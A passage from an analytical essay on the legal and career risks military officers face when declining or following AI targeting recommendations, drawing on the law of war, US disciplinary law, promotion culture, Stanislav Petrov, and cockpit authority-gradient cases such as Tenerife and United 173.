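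Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, traces the duty to take precautions back through the earlier stages of targeting. People decide which groups are lawful targets, how to sort individuals into those groups, and which features to use. The system then classifies individuals, and other people locate those it has marked. Because Article 57 covers everyone who plans or decides on an attack, Wolf argues that precautions are due at every stage. If the disputed account of Lavender is correct, lowering the score at which the system marked someone as a militant could have created more errors than any one analyst could catch.

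Human Rights Watch argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use lack of time as an excuse. This is persuasive when applied to the force, which could have hired more analysts or approved fewer strikes. An individual officer who was given only twenty seconds to review a target has a better excuse, unless the officer could have allowed more time.

### Why declining a strike seldom breaks the law of war

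Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I restrict attacks, but they do not oblige a commander to attack a lawful target. The Nuremberg tribunal reasoned similarly when Field Marshal Wilhelm List said he had lacked the troops to control the territory. It replied that he could have limited his operations or withdrawn, and that commanders must obey the law even if doing so loses them a battle or a war.

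The law requires commanders to act in a few cases. A commander in occupied territory must protect its inhabitants, and any commander must try to stop crimes by his or her own troops. A commander who could have stopped a massacre by subordinates but did nothing may have broken the law. Even then, the duty is to stop the killing by some lawful means, which seldom has to be the particular strike an AI has recommended.

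An officer who lets a real enemy escape through fear, laziness or a misread image usually hasn't violated the law of war. The law of war therefore sets the penalty for wrongly declining a strike (*b* in the formula for self-protective decisions) close to zero. If officers worried about nothing else, they would decline whenever they had a doubt. But the penalty for wrongly following a recommendation (*a*) is often small too, because a reasonable mistake is not a crime.

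An officer who changes a recommendation, for example by using artillery instead of a guided missile, is still planning an attack and must take precautions for it.

### When a recommendation becomes an order

The legal risk of declining a strike comes from military disciplinary law. In the United States, the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes disobeying a superior's lawful order and dereliction of duty offences. A separate article, on misbehaviour before the enemy, covers people who endanger their unit through neglect or wilfully fail to do their utmost against enemy forces they have a duty to engage. Other countries have comparable offences, though the details differ.

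A recommendation becomes an order when a person with authority adopts it. If a colonel reads a recommendation and tells a major to carry out the strike, the major has an order, even though the colonel had only advice. A commander can also adopt recommendations in advance by ordering a battery to fire on every rocket launcher the system identifies in a given area.

Under the US *Manual for Courts-Martial*, an order must be a specific instruction, but its form does not matter, so a task that appears on a gun crew's screen after an approver clicks a button could count. Neither a broad policy of using the system nor a general's complaint that approvals are too slow would oblige anyone to strike a particular building. Some of the Israeli officers who described Lavender said they had to treat its output like an order. If so, that obligation came from the superiors who told them to do so.

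An officer with delegated authority to approve strikes also uses that authority when refusing one. Unless a superior has ordered the strike, the officer has no order to disobey, so dereliction is the more realistic charge. Just Security explains that prosecutors must show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. It discusses dereliction as a possible charge for anyone who failed to verify the Minab target, but the same offence could apply to an officer who neglected a real threat. A charge of negligence depends on how much care the officer took. An officer who examined the evidence and waited for a stated reason would be hard to convict, whatever happened next, but one who left an urgent warning of an attack unread for an hour would be much easier to convict.

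An officer who declines faces more risk once a superior has ordered the strike. Courts-martial generally presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and under the manual a subordinate disobeys it "at the peril of the subordinate". The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to kill prisoners. A subordinate who obeys has a defence unless he or she knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

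These rules favour obedience in doubtful cases. If the evidence for a target is thin, an officer who obeys probably has a defence, while one who refuses has to overcome the presumption that the order is lawful. An officer who wants to decline is therefore safer raising the doubt before a superior adopts the recommendation. Protesting does not protect an officer who then carries out a plainly criminal order. List had protested against orders for harsher measures, but the tribunal still held him responsible for the reprisal killings he failed to stop.

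No publicly known court-martial appears to have tried an officer for declining an AI recommendation, so we can only infer from older rules how a military court would treat the AI's output as evidence.

### When the machine recommends waiting

When a system recommends holding fire or checking again, its warning becomes part of the information available to the officer. An officer who attacks anyway and skips a feasible check may have breached Article 57, even if the target turns out to be military, because the duty to verify applies before the attack.

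A warning can also change how a court sees the officer's state of mind. An officer who never learned that families had moved into a building may have made an honest mistake, but one who read a warning about them and fired without checking took a known risk, which could amount to recklessness under the test in Galić's case. The log of the warning would also show that the officer received it, though not how carefully he or she read it.

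Ignoring a warning is sometimes reasonable. The officer may have a newer report from a patrol, or the system may issue the same warning for almost every building in a city. If a missile is already heading for the officer's ship, there may be no time for another check. The legal test is still what a reasonable commander would have done, and a machine's warning is one piece of evidence in applying it.

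Warnings can matter even after the first missile has landed, because the duty to take care to spare civilians continues throughout an attack. Just Security reports that at Minab the principal moved surviving pupils to a prayer room after the first impact, and the second missile hit that room. Investigators have to establish whether anyone reassessed the target between strikes. If a system had shown children in the compound and there had been time to stop the remaining missiles, continuing would have been very hard to justify.

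### Whether departing from a good system is unreasonable

A commander who rejects the recommendations of a system with a strong record may look reckless, while following them may look reasonable. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) gives part of the reasoning for this view. The law of targeting leaves commanders a good deal of discretion, but software needs precise parameters, so Vestner expects the law to become more objective as forces turn legal judgments into numbers. A lawyer could go further and argue that a commander who rejects the output of a well-tested system has departed from the objective standard.

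That further step is doubtful. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) rejects a single threshold of certainty above which a commander may attack. A score of 0.90 might justify striking a launcher that is about to fire, but not a building that will still be there tomorrow. The score also doesn't show whether anyone took the available precautions. A good record helps show that following the system was reasonable, but it cannot replace a check the officer had time to make.

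The argument also treats advice to strike and advice to hold fire alike. When an officer rejects advice to strike, no attack takes place, so even a foolish rejection seldom breaks the law of war. It is much fairer to suspect an officer who rejects a reliable system's advice to hold fire.

#### Proportionality and precautions

The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) that decision-support software may reduce the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage to a calculation. One of her examples is the casualty cutoff value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer needs approval from a superior. The cutoff only determines who may approve a strike, but an officer who sees an estimate of six deaths and a cutoff of ten may conclude that the strike is lawful. The officer can still refuse on the grounds that six deaths are too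 many for that target.

Commanders have to estimate civilian harm somehow. The test from Galić's case assumes a well-informed person, and a better estimate makes the commander better informed. Human judgment can also fail when the numbers are clear. In late 2023, Israel used an experimental AI tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, from his phone calls. Scharf and Bazzy recount in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (2026) that the military approved a strike despite internal warnings that it would have to destroy several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Scharf and Bazzy think the case shows how AI complicates accountability, but an officer who refused could have cited those warnings without disputing the machine's estimate of where Biari was.

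In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) focus on precautions and argue that the speed and scale of AI targeting, system errors and user biases can together undermine the duty to verify. The danger is greatest when a force uses the time it saves to approve more strikes rather than to check each one.

Israel says its staff verify targets in a wider process, as they would without AI. That is a sound legal point if the process works as described, since Article 57 does not require the final approver to repeat every check. Wolf adds that people can take some precautions before an operator sees a name, for instance when choosing which features the system should use. A short final review might then be enough, but each stage has to be a real check. The target goes unverified if the analysts and the approver each rely on the other to catch errors.

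#### Criminal responsibility

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. By analogy, a commander would have to ensure that a system was properly tested, monitor it and intervene when it went wrong. An officer who approved a bad target might claim to have made a reasonable mistake, and the claim could depend on whether relying on the system was justified given its known limits. Officers would then have more reason to decline a doubtful strike, because following the machine would be a weaker excuse.

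The analogy has a serious weakness because command responsibility normally requires a crime by a subordinate, and Scharf and Bazzy accept that software has no intent. If a system mislabels a shelter and everyone who handles the target honestly believes the label, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

A second proposal is to treat people who knowingly use a risky system as accessories. It draws on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014 for helping fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro. But Katanga contributed to the crimes of a group that shared a criminal purpose, which is different from trying to hit weapons stores with a system known to be wrong one time in ten. Officers who do that could still be reckless, especially if they skip checks that would catch the errors.

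Just Security considers a war crimes prosecution over Minab unlikely if the strike was a genuine mistake, because the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. It also doubts that command responsibility would apply, but it describes the test too narrowly. In its account, a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. Under the statute, the conscious disregard standard applies only to civilian superiors, and a military commander can be liable if he or she should have known of the violation. Even then, command responsibility requires an underlying crime, and a genuine mistake generally would not be one.

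A dereliction charge avoids that problem because it requires only that someone neglected a duty, so it can be used against a careless approver without new doctrine. It does not cover the civilian programmers and contractors whom Scharf and Bazzy also want to hold responsible, and it works only if the armed forces are willing to prosecute their own members.

#### The standard Australia has not chosen

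The Cove's 2026 article asks what standard applies when an Australian commander receives a recommendation from a partner's system and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. It finds no answer in published Australian doctrine. The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Britain uses "appropriate human oversight". NATO refers to judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons.

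The article itself gives the best reply, which is that all these policies rest on the same law and the reasonable commander test still applies. An Australian officer cannot approve an unlawful strike just because an ally's policy allows it. However, Australia lacks a procedure for applying the test under pressure. The article sets out five questions for the legal officer. The first is whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". If the answer is no, the commander would have a recognised reason to decline. The article ends by reminding officers that they can say no, but it does not discuss how disciplinary law would treat an officer who did.

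### One doubtful building

Suppose a system recommends a strike on a building at the edge of a town. It identifies the building as a rocket store with a score of 0.90. The newest image of the building is fourteen months old, but a drone could photograph it in fifteen minutes. A US major has authority to approve the strike. A friendly convoy will come within range of any rockets there in two hours, but nothing suggests that anyone is preparing to fire.

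| What the major does | Law of war | US military discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes at once | Probable breach of the duty to verify | Possible dereliction for skipping the check |
| Waits for the drone | No breach | Little risk |
| Refuses, and rockets later hit the convoy | No breach | Possible dereliction if the major neglected the threat |
| Refuses after a colonel orders the strike | No breach | Possible disobedience, unless the order was unlawful |
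| Strikes despite a machine's advice to re-check | Probable breach, with evidence of recklessness | Possible dereliction, with the warning as evidence |

If the major strikes at once, he or she probably breaches the law whatever the building contains, because the check would take fifteen minutes and there are two hours to spare. In practice, nobody is likely to investigate if the building was full of rockets. If families were sheltering there, the inquiry would focus on the old image. A war crimes conviction would still be unlikely unless the major knew about the families or consciously ignored the risk.

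Now suppose the drone's camera shows only closed doors, and the major refuses the strike. Two hours later, rockets from the building kill four soldiers in the convoy. The major has not broken the law of war, but investigators will ask what the major did about the threat after refusing. Having warned the convoy and kept the drone overhead would be a good defense against a charge of dereliction. A major who took no further action may not have one, even if refusing the strike was reasonable.

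If the drone operator sees men loading a launcher as the convoy comes into range, another check may no longer be feasible, and the launcher is much better evidence than the system's score. Striking would probably be lawful if the expected civilian harm was not excessive. Refusing would still not breach the law of war, but the major would need a strong reason for leaving the convoy at risk, such as children beside the launcher.

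If a colonel orders the strike before the drone arrives, the major's position is harder. An old photograph probably doesn't make the order patently illegal, so refusing outright is risky. The major can tell the colonel how old the image is and ask for a fifteen-minute delay. A colonel who refuses the delay does so knowing the image's age, and could not later claim otherwise. If the drone arrives first and shows families in the yard and no sign of weapons, the major should refuse, because obeying an order to attack people known to be civilians would be a crime.

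## What declining can do to a career

A major who delays a strike fifteen minutes to wait for a drone runs little legal risk, but the colonel who wanted the strike at once may also write the major's next evaluation. The colonel can hurt the major's career by ranking another major higher, without making any accusation or mentioning the strike.

### Evaluations and promotion boards

In the US Army, two superiors usually evaluate an officer each year. The rater, normally the officer's immediate boss, describes the officer's work. The senior rater, one level up, compares the officer's potential with that of others of the same rank and can give the top rating, "most qualified", to fewer than half of them. A promotion board later reads the files of everyone eligible, often spending only a few minutes on each. Under guidelines that accompanied a 1980 law on officer careers, about 80% of captains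 would rise to major, 70% of majors to lieutenant colonel and 50% of lieutenant colonels to colonel. At those rates, 28% of the captains who stayed in the army would become colonels. Officers whom the boards pass over twice often have to leave.

Suppose a senior rater has ten good majors and can put four in the top group. All ten make sound decisions most days, so those decisions do little to distinguish them. A visible incident gives the rater an easy reason to leave someone out.

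The risk also grows with each refusal. If every declined strike has a 1% chance of leading to harm that superiors trace back to the decision, an officer who declines five in a tour has about a 5% chance of at least one such incident, and an officer who declines twenty has about an 18% chance. The refusals may also have prevented several wrongful strikes, but that benefit probably won't appear in the officer's file. Approvals carry a similar risk if wrongful strikes come to light, so the incentive depends on which errors superiors notice and blame, as in the threshold formula.

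Commanders can also lose their posts. A superior may relieve a commander over a "loss of confidence", without a court-martial or a finding of misconduct, and few officers are promoted after that. Glenn Brindel, the captain of the Stark, lost his command after the Iraqi attack on his ship, received a letter of reprimand and retired early. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes, whose ship shot down an airliner, finished his tour. In 1990 the Navy gave him the Legion of Merit for his time in command, with a citation that did not mention the airliner. Officers who compared the two careers could easily have concluded that it was safer to fire. But two cases are too few to show a pattern, and Brindel's failure was that he did not defend his ship, which is different from rejecting advice.

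The armed forces know little about how well their evaluations reward good judgment. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, compared the four services' systems with 11 key practices for evaluating performance. All four fully followed the same five. The GAO recommended that each service develop a plan to evaluate its own system.

### Zero-defect culture

In a zero-defect culture, a single visible mistake can end a career. US Army researchers have written about this problem, and the false reporting that goes with it, since the Vietnam War. A 1970 Army War College study found inaccurate reporting "rampant throughout the Army" and quoted a captain who thought it necessary to lie, cheat and steal to meet senior officers' demands.

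Wong and Gerras returned to the subject 45 years later in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015). Both were retired Army officers teaching or doing research at the War College. They held discussions with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, and started with compulsory training. By a 2002 count, company commanders had to fit 297 days of required training into 256 available days. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found no company that could complete everything required before a deployment, yet units continued to report full compliance.

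Competition for promotion was part of the reason officers overstated compliance. One officer described being the only company commander to report an honest 85% when everyone else had reported 100%. Another said colleagues were "all kind of vultures" toward anyone who told the truth, and that an officer who wanted a long career had to appease the person above. War on the Rocks' *Lying to Ourselves*, a commentary on the study, warned that reporting less than full compliance could "destroy a career".

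Refusing a target is also bad news for the headquarters, because it leaves the target list shorter than expected. An officer who is afraid to deliver that news can approve the target or claim to have made a check that never took place. Wong and Gerras found that officers who repeatedly signed for things that had not happened stopped seeing a moral choice in it, which psychologists call ethical fading. They argue that it is easier to lie by ticking a box or signing digitally than to a superior's face. If a force makes every approver tick a box confirming an independent review of the evidence, the log could therefore be complete but largely false, and could mislead anyone who relies on it to prove human control.

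Some of the evasion they describe involved decisions to shoot. One officer recalled that companies in his battalion returned fire after mortar or rocket attacks without an accurate location for the attackers. Others in the battalion knew and kept quiet. The area was remote and the officer thought the risk to bystanders was low, but nobody higher in the chain of command had the chance to judge that risk.

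The study has limits as evidence about AI. It did not use a random sample or count how often officers lied, and it took place while the Army was shrinking, which made competition for promotion worse. The officers also distinguished paperwork they considered pointless from reports that mattered. One said that people sent casualty and enemy-contact reports promptly and accurately because they understood what the reports were for. Officers may likewise take more care over a strike than over a training certificate, though that could change if they had to confirm eighty targets an hour.

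### Speed and adoption as goals

Careers also depend on what an organisation's leaders currently value. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) adopted on January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Although he was discussing how quickly the department adopts AI, not how quickly an officer approves a strike, officers can infer that their leaders worry more about moving too slowly than about errors made by AI.

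The strategy ties funding to the use of AI. The Pentagon's AI office must measure how much people use each system and what it contributes to missions, and those figures will largely decide future funding. Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a budget review. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not in statute, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted to eliminate "blockers". He also wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, so an officer could have to judge the output of a model that colleagues have used for only a few weeks.

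The strategy does not tie an officer's evaluation to using AI or accepting its recommendations. Hegseth called his expectations "AI fitness standards" for the joint force, but attached no test or penalty for individuals.

He described adoption rates and cycle time as "decisive variables". An officer who opens Maven, studies a proposed target and rejects it has still used Maven, so the rejection does not lower the adoption rate. Waiting for a drone, however, lengthens the cycle, and if superiors judge a headquarters by its cycle time, its commander has a reason to dislike even a sensible delay. The strategy requires cycle-time figures for its seven priority projects, including Agent Network, which develops AI for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

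Hegseth had already told everyone in the department to use AI. He wrote in December that it should be "in your battle rhythm every single day" (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). That order concerned GenAI.mil, a platform for tasks such as research and writing documents, and did not require anyone to follow AI advice on targets.

Maven's new status as a program of record probably matters more to an approver. In the March memo that made the change, Deputy Secretary Feinberg called "AI-enabled decision-making" the cornerstone of the plan to connect the services' sensors, weapons and commanders. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the change was a signal to the services to organise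 training and maintenance. By May, Stanley reported more than 50,000 users. Once staff schools teach planning on Maven and every headquarters uses it, an officer who prefers another source will have to explain why.

Formal training, which Probasco said had been missing, could help officers who want to refuse by teaching them when to reject the system's output. Much depends on how Maven develops. It now produces targets for humans to review, but a former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the military could in theory start "doing targeting off of it".

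### The promise to forgive honest mistakes

Hegseth has also promised that mistakes will do less damage to careers. In September 2025 he told hundreds of generals and admirals that he was ending the "zero-defect command culture". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's transcript, *Hegseth's Speech to Generals and Admirals*, he complained that peacetime leaders wanted a "blemish-free record" above all, and said "earnest mistakes" should not count against officers throughout their careers.

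He issued several memos on the same day, including the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025), which addressed the old complaint about compulsory training. Another ordered that the rules on adverse information, the unfavourable findings about an officer that can go before a promotion board, be revised within 45 days. The new rules would require a preponderance of the evidence for such findings. Boards would generally disregard findings more than ten years old, and could not hold the same episode against an officer at successive promotions unless the law required it. A third memo directed that an open investigation alone should not block a promotion in most circumstances.

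The new rules would help an officer who faced an inquiry after declining a strike, but they do much less about a quietly lowered rating. A senior rater who marks someone "highly qualified" instead of "most qualified" has made no adverse finding and does not have to prove anything. Hegseth also said he wanted "risk-takers and aggressive leaders". An officer might reasonably expect him to forgive a rash strike sooner than an overcautious refusal, although he did not say so, and rejecting the official system's advice is also a way of taking a risk.

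American commanders have sometimes benefited from restraint. At Midway in June 1942, Rear Admiral Raymond Spruance turned his carriers away from the Japanese fleet for the night instead of pursuing it. Some officers criticised him as timid, but the Japanese had been hoping for a night battle, in which they would have had the advantage. He received the Distinguished Service Medal for Midway and was a full admiral within two years. Promotion boards twice declined to make Colonel H. R. McMaster a general, although many people admired his 2005 campaign in the Iraqi city of Tal Afar, which relied on protecting the population. He succeeded in 2008, after the Army had brought General David Petraeus, who valued his independent judgment, back from Iraq to lead the board.

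The Pentagon is now changing what those readers look for. In a May 2026 memo quoted by Stars and Stripes (2026), Hegseth ordered a promotion system focused on "joint warfighting ability". Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon adds new 'warfighter' evaluation for officers seeking first star*, reports that colonels and Navy captains who hope to become one-star generals and admirals will take a new test in which they make decisions about a military problem under pressure. The memo setting up the test, which Task & Purpose authenticated, lists operational analysis, communication and decision-making as the skills to assess. A July letter from the Office of Rep. Cisneros (2026) shows that members of Congress wanted to know more.

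A test for officers could reward good refusals. Examiners could give candidates a machine recommendation with a planted error and score how they found it and what they did next. If the examiners mainly scored speed, ambitious colonels would learn to approve quickly.

### Stanislav Petrov

The best-known officer to reject a machine's warning is Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov of the Soviet Union. On the night of September 26, 1983, he was on duty at a command centre near Moscow that monitored early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more, and rated the alert as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high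 clouds for missiles.

Petrov's job was to pass his judgment up to people who might launch. He could not launch anything himself, so he was closer to an analyst who rejects a target than to the commander who approves one.

Petrov said that his superior, General Yury Votintsev, at first praised him and promised him a reward. Investigators then asked why he had not filled in the log during the alarm, and he received a reprimand for it. He never got the reward, moved to a less sensitive post and retired early. Petrov denied that the army forced him out, as some Western accounts claim, so it is an exaggeration to say that he lost his career for being right.

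Petrov said he received no reward because honouring him would have meant punishing the commanders and influential scientists responsible for the faulty system. An officer who correctly declines a recommendation can therefore embarrass powerful people by exposing a defect in a system they backed. Rejecting one truck on a Maven target list would hardly embarrass anyone, since everyone expects some errors. But an officer might embarrass them by repeatedly rejecting a whole category of targets because the model could not recognise them. The complaint would reach people whose funding depends on how much others use the system. Petrov's account is one man's recollection of a secretive Soviet institution, so it does not show how often this happens.

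### Officers removed after unwelcome warnings

Several officers in the United States were recently removed after assessments or warnings that senior leaders did not want to hear. None of them is known to have refused AI advice.

The most prominent case is that of Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. After US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, President Trump said that they had "obliterated" the programme. An assessment by Kruse's agency found that they had not. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN) that the finding outraged Hegseth and the White House, and that Kruse later lost his job. Cohen gives no official reason, so the link between the assessment and his removal is an inference, though a natural one.

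The episode may have affected the inquiry into the Minab school strike. Analysts normally carry out a detailed third stage of damage assessment after a noteworthy strike, but by early July nobody had ordered one for Minab. One of Cohen's sources said leaders did not want to repeat the previous year's embarrassment. A US official said instead that a separate internal investigation had replaced the third stage. Central Command had received a report from that investigation in April and had still not released it.

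Cohen also reports that military databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. If the sources are right, some people in the chain had a reason to stop and check, even if the final approver saw only a military label. Cohen does not attribute the warnings to AI, but they served the same purpose as a machine's advice to re-check. Officers who follow such advice need to know that superiors in a hurry will accept the delay.

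Before an attack killed six US soldiers in Kuwait, another group of officers had urged commanders in the Middle East to deploy a cheap Ukrainian defence against Iranian Shahed drones. Political Wire's *Pentagon Ignored Army's Warnings About Iran's Drones* (2026) quotes the journalist Simon Shuster, who wrote that several of these officers "have since been fired or forced into early retirement". The quoted passage does not show that the warnings were the reason. The officers were also asking for faster action, so this is not simply a case of leaders punishing caution.

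Hegseth has also stopped promotions for reasons that appear to have nothing to do with warnings. NPR's *Defense Secretary Hegseth intervened to stop promotions of Black and female officers* (2026) confirmed that he had intervened against Army officers in line to become one-star generals, and one official said he was weeding out people considered ideologically incompatible. Washington Examiner's *Hegseth blocks one-star promotions as Pentagon claims evidence of meritocracy* (2026) reports that he blocked nine Navy officers whom a board of admirals had chosen. Defense secretaries can intervene for cause but seldom do. These cases mean that an officer deciding whether to send an unwelcome judgment up the chain of command may not be promoted even with a strong record and a board's approval.

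Jobs focused on caution have also become scarcer. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, whose work included mapping where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. As a result, an officer who recommends holding fire has fewer colleagues whose jobs give them a reason to support that recommendation.

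There appears to be no publicly documented case of a military punishing or rewarding an officer for declining an AI recommendation. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because evaluations are confidential, most targeting records are secret, and a senior rater who marks an officer down for slowing the target list need not record the reason. Credit would be just as hard to trace, since a commander who valued an officer's scepticism might describe it only as "sound judgment under pressure".

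## How rank affects who can challenge the machine

When an officer has a doubt, the superiors who write that officer's evaluation are often in the room. Juniors stay quiet partly to protect their careers and partly because they assume a senior person knows better. An authority gradient is the difference in status that makes a junior team member reluctant to challenge a senior one. Much of the evidence on it comes from aviation, where two crashes in the late 1970s changed how airlines train their crews.

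### Tenerife, 1977

On March 27, 1977, KLM and Pan Am Boeing 747s collided on a runway at Los Rodeos airport in Tenerife, killing 583 people. Both planes had been diverted there after a bomb exploded at the airport on neighbouring Gran Canaria. Low cloud hid the runway from the tower, and under new Dutch rules the KLM captain could be prosecuted if his crew exceeded their working hours. He began taking off without clearance while the Pan Am plane was still taxiing towards him.

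About thirty seconds before the captain began the take-off, the co-pilot held him back by pointing out that they had no clearance from air traffic control, according to the transcript in *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a case study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The captain replied that he knew, and told him to ask. The tower then gave them a route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. The captain opened the throttles while the co-pilot was still reading the route back, and this time the co-pilot did not object. He ended his message with "we're now at takeoff", and the controller thought he meant that they were in position and waiting.

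The tower told KLM to stand by just as Pan Am said it was still on the runway. The two transmissions overlapped and caused a whistle in the KLM cockpit. Seconds later, the KLM flight engineer heard Pan Am promise to report when it was clear, and asked the captain whether the other plane was off the runway. The captain didn't catch the question, so the engineer repeated it, and the captain answered with an emphatic yes. Neither the engineer nor the co-pilot said anything more about it, and the planes collided about 13 seconds later.

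The Spanish *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) lists that answer among the captain's four fundamental errors. The investigators thought his "great prestige" might have made it hard for the other two men to imagine him making such a mistake. He was KLM's chief flying instructor, and a passage reprinted in Australian Aviation's *Air Safety, Tragedy at Teneriffe* (1979) notes that he had certified the co-pilot to fly the 747. His seniority may also have contributed to the error. Instructors in a simulator usually act as the controller too, so he was used to taking off without waiting for permission.

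The engineer who asked the right question had more flying hours than either pilot. The accident summary *B742 / B741, Tenerife Canary Islands Spain, 1977* lists 17,031 hours for him, 11,700 for the captain and 9,200 for the co-pilot, only 95 of them on the 747.

Everyone on the KLM plane died, so the investigators could only infer why the crew fell silent. They heard nothing abnormal in how the crew handled authority on the cockpit recording, and the co-pilot had corrected the captain less than a minute before. The engineer may have been afraid to press the point, or may have believed the answer he got.

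### United 173, 1978

On December 28, 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 with 189 people on board was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear dropped with a thump and a warning light failed to confirm that the gear had locked. The crew circled near the airport for about an hour while they checked the gear and prepared the passengers for a rough landing. Then the plane ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten people.

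The fuel gauges worked, and the crew read them aloud several times. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, set out the readings in its *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). The right-hand column of the table is calculated from the plane's burn rate of about 220 pounds of fuel a minute.

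| Fuel the crew reported | What the captain did next | Flying time left |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 pounds | Asked for landing figures based on another fifteen minutes in the air | About 23 minutes |
| 4,000 pounds | Sent the flight engineer to see how the cabin was getting on | About 18 minutes |
| 3,000 pounds | Discussed what to do if the gear collapsed on landing | About 14 minutes |

Nobody stated the figures in the last column. The flight engineer came closest when he warned that the captain's plan for another fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here", but he then worked out the landing figures anyway. The first officer asked about the fuel more than once but did not say that they should land, and he later accepted a heading that took them away from the airport. He said outright that they had to get the plane on the ground only after an engine had failed.

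The NTSB mainly blamed the captain, who had 27,638 flying hours and was preoccupied with the landing gear. It also found that the other two crew members had failed "either to fully comprehend the criticality of the fuel state" or to get their concern across. The board did not decide which, but the two failures need different remedies. A crew member who hasn't done the fuel calculation needs a better display or a better habit, while one who has done it and keeps quiet needs a way to speak up. United's manual already told crew members to advise the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practice, but that instruction did not help.

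### Crew resource management

The board asked the regulator to have airlines train captains in "participative management" and the rest of the cockpit crew in assertiveness. United started such a programme in 1981, and other airlines and air forces followed. This training, called crew resource management, teaches junior crew to challenge their seniors and seniors to listen.

Juniors learn graded assertiveness, a sequence of increasingly direct statements. Courses divide it up differently, but a common version has four steps. On United 173, they might have gone like this:

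1. Probe. The engineer asks how many minutes of flying 5,000 pounds will give them.
2. Alert. He tells the captain that the engines will stop in 23 minutes.
3. Challenge. He says that they need to turn towards the runway now.
4. Emergency. The first officer tells the tower that they are landing immediately, and takes the controls if the captain does not respond.

Under the two-challenge rule, a crew member who has raised a safety concern twice without an adequate response must take stronger action, which for a co-pilot can mean taking control. Hospitals borrowed the rule, and there stronger action usually means calling another senior doctor. A junior who follows the rule is doing what the organisation requires, so the senior has less reason to take offence.

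The captain should also ask for disagreement in the preflight briefing, hear what the others think before announcing a view, and answer a challenge with a reason. At Tenerife the engineer asked twice and got an answer, but under the rule he would still have had to decide whether a confident "yes" was adequate. A better-trained captain might have asked the engineer what he had heard.

### Whether the training works

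In 1994 the NTSB reviewed 37 major accidents on US airlines between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew had made errors. In 31 of them, someone had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's mistake. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. Captains probably correct first officers more readily than first officers correct them, though captains may also take the controls when conditions are bad. Where the board knew how long the two pilots had been working together, nearly three-quarters of the accidents had happened on their first day together. The review covered only accidents, so it could not count those that a junior's challenge had prevented.

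In a 1971 simulator study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during the final approach, and about a quarter of the flights hit the ground because the co-pilot did not take over in time.

In 1966 Hofling and colleagues had an unknown doctor telephone 22 nurses and order a dose of an unfamiliar drug at twice the maximum on the label. Twenty-one set out to give it before an observer stopped them. When Rank and Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them consult colleagues, 16 of 18 refused. The nurses in the later study had no special training in assertiveness, which suggests that knowing enough to recognise an error and having someone to ask about it can matter as much as boldness.

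The evidence on the training is mixed. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught 40 trainee anaesthetists the two-challenge rule between two simulated operations, and the trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively in the second. But the study had no untrained comparison group, and the trainees may have guessed what the second operation was testing. In a randomised trial of 71 qualified anaesthetists by Raemer and colleagues (2016), those who had attended a workshop on speaking up did not challenge others significantly more than those who had not. Salas and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 evaluations of crew resource management and found that trainees liked it and often behaved differently in simulators, but could not establish that it had reduced accidents. Flying has become far safer since 1978, but airlines also introduced better warning systems and aircraft during those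 years.

A short course on speaking up would probably do little by itself for a targeting cell. Airlines repeat the training, examine pilots on it and build it into their checklists.

### The analyst and the commander

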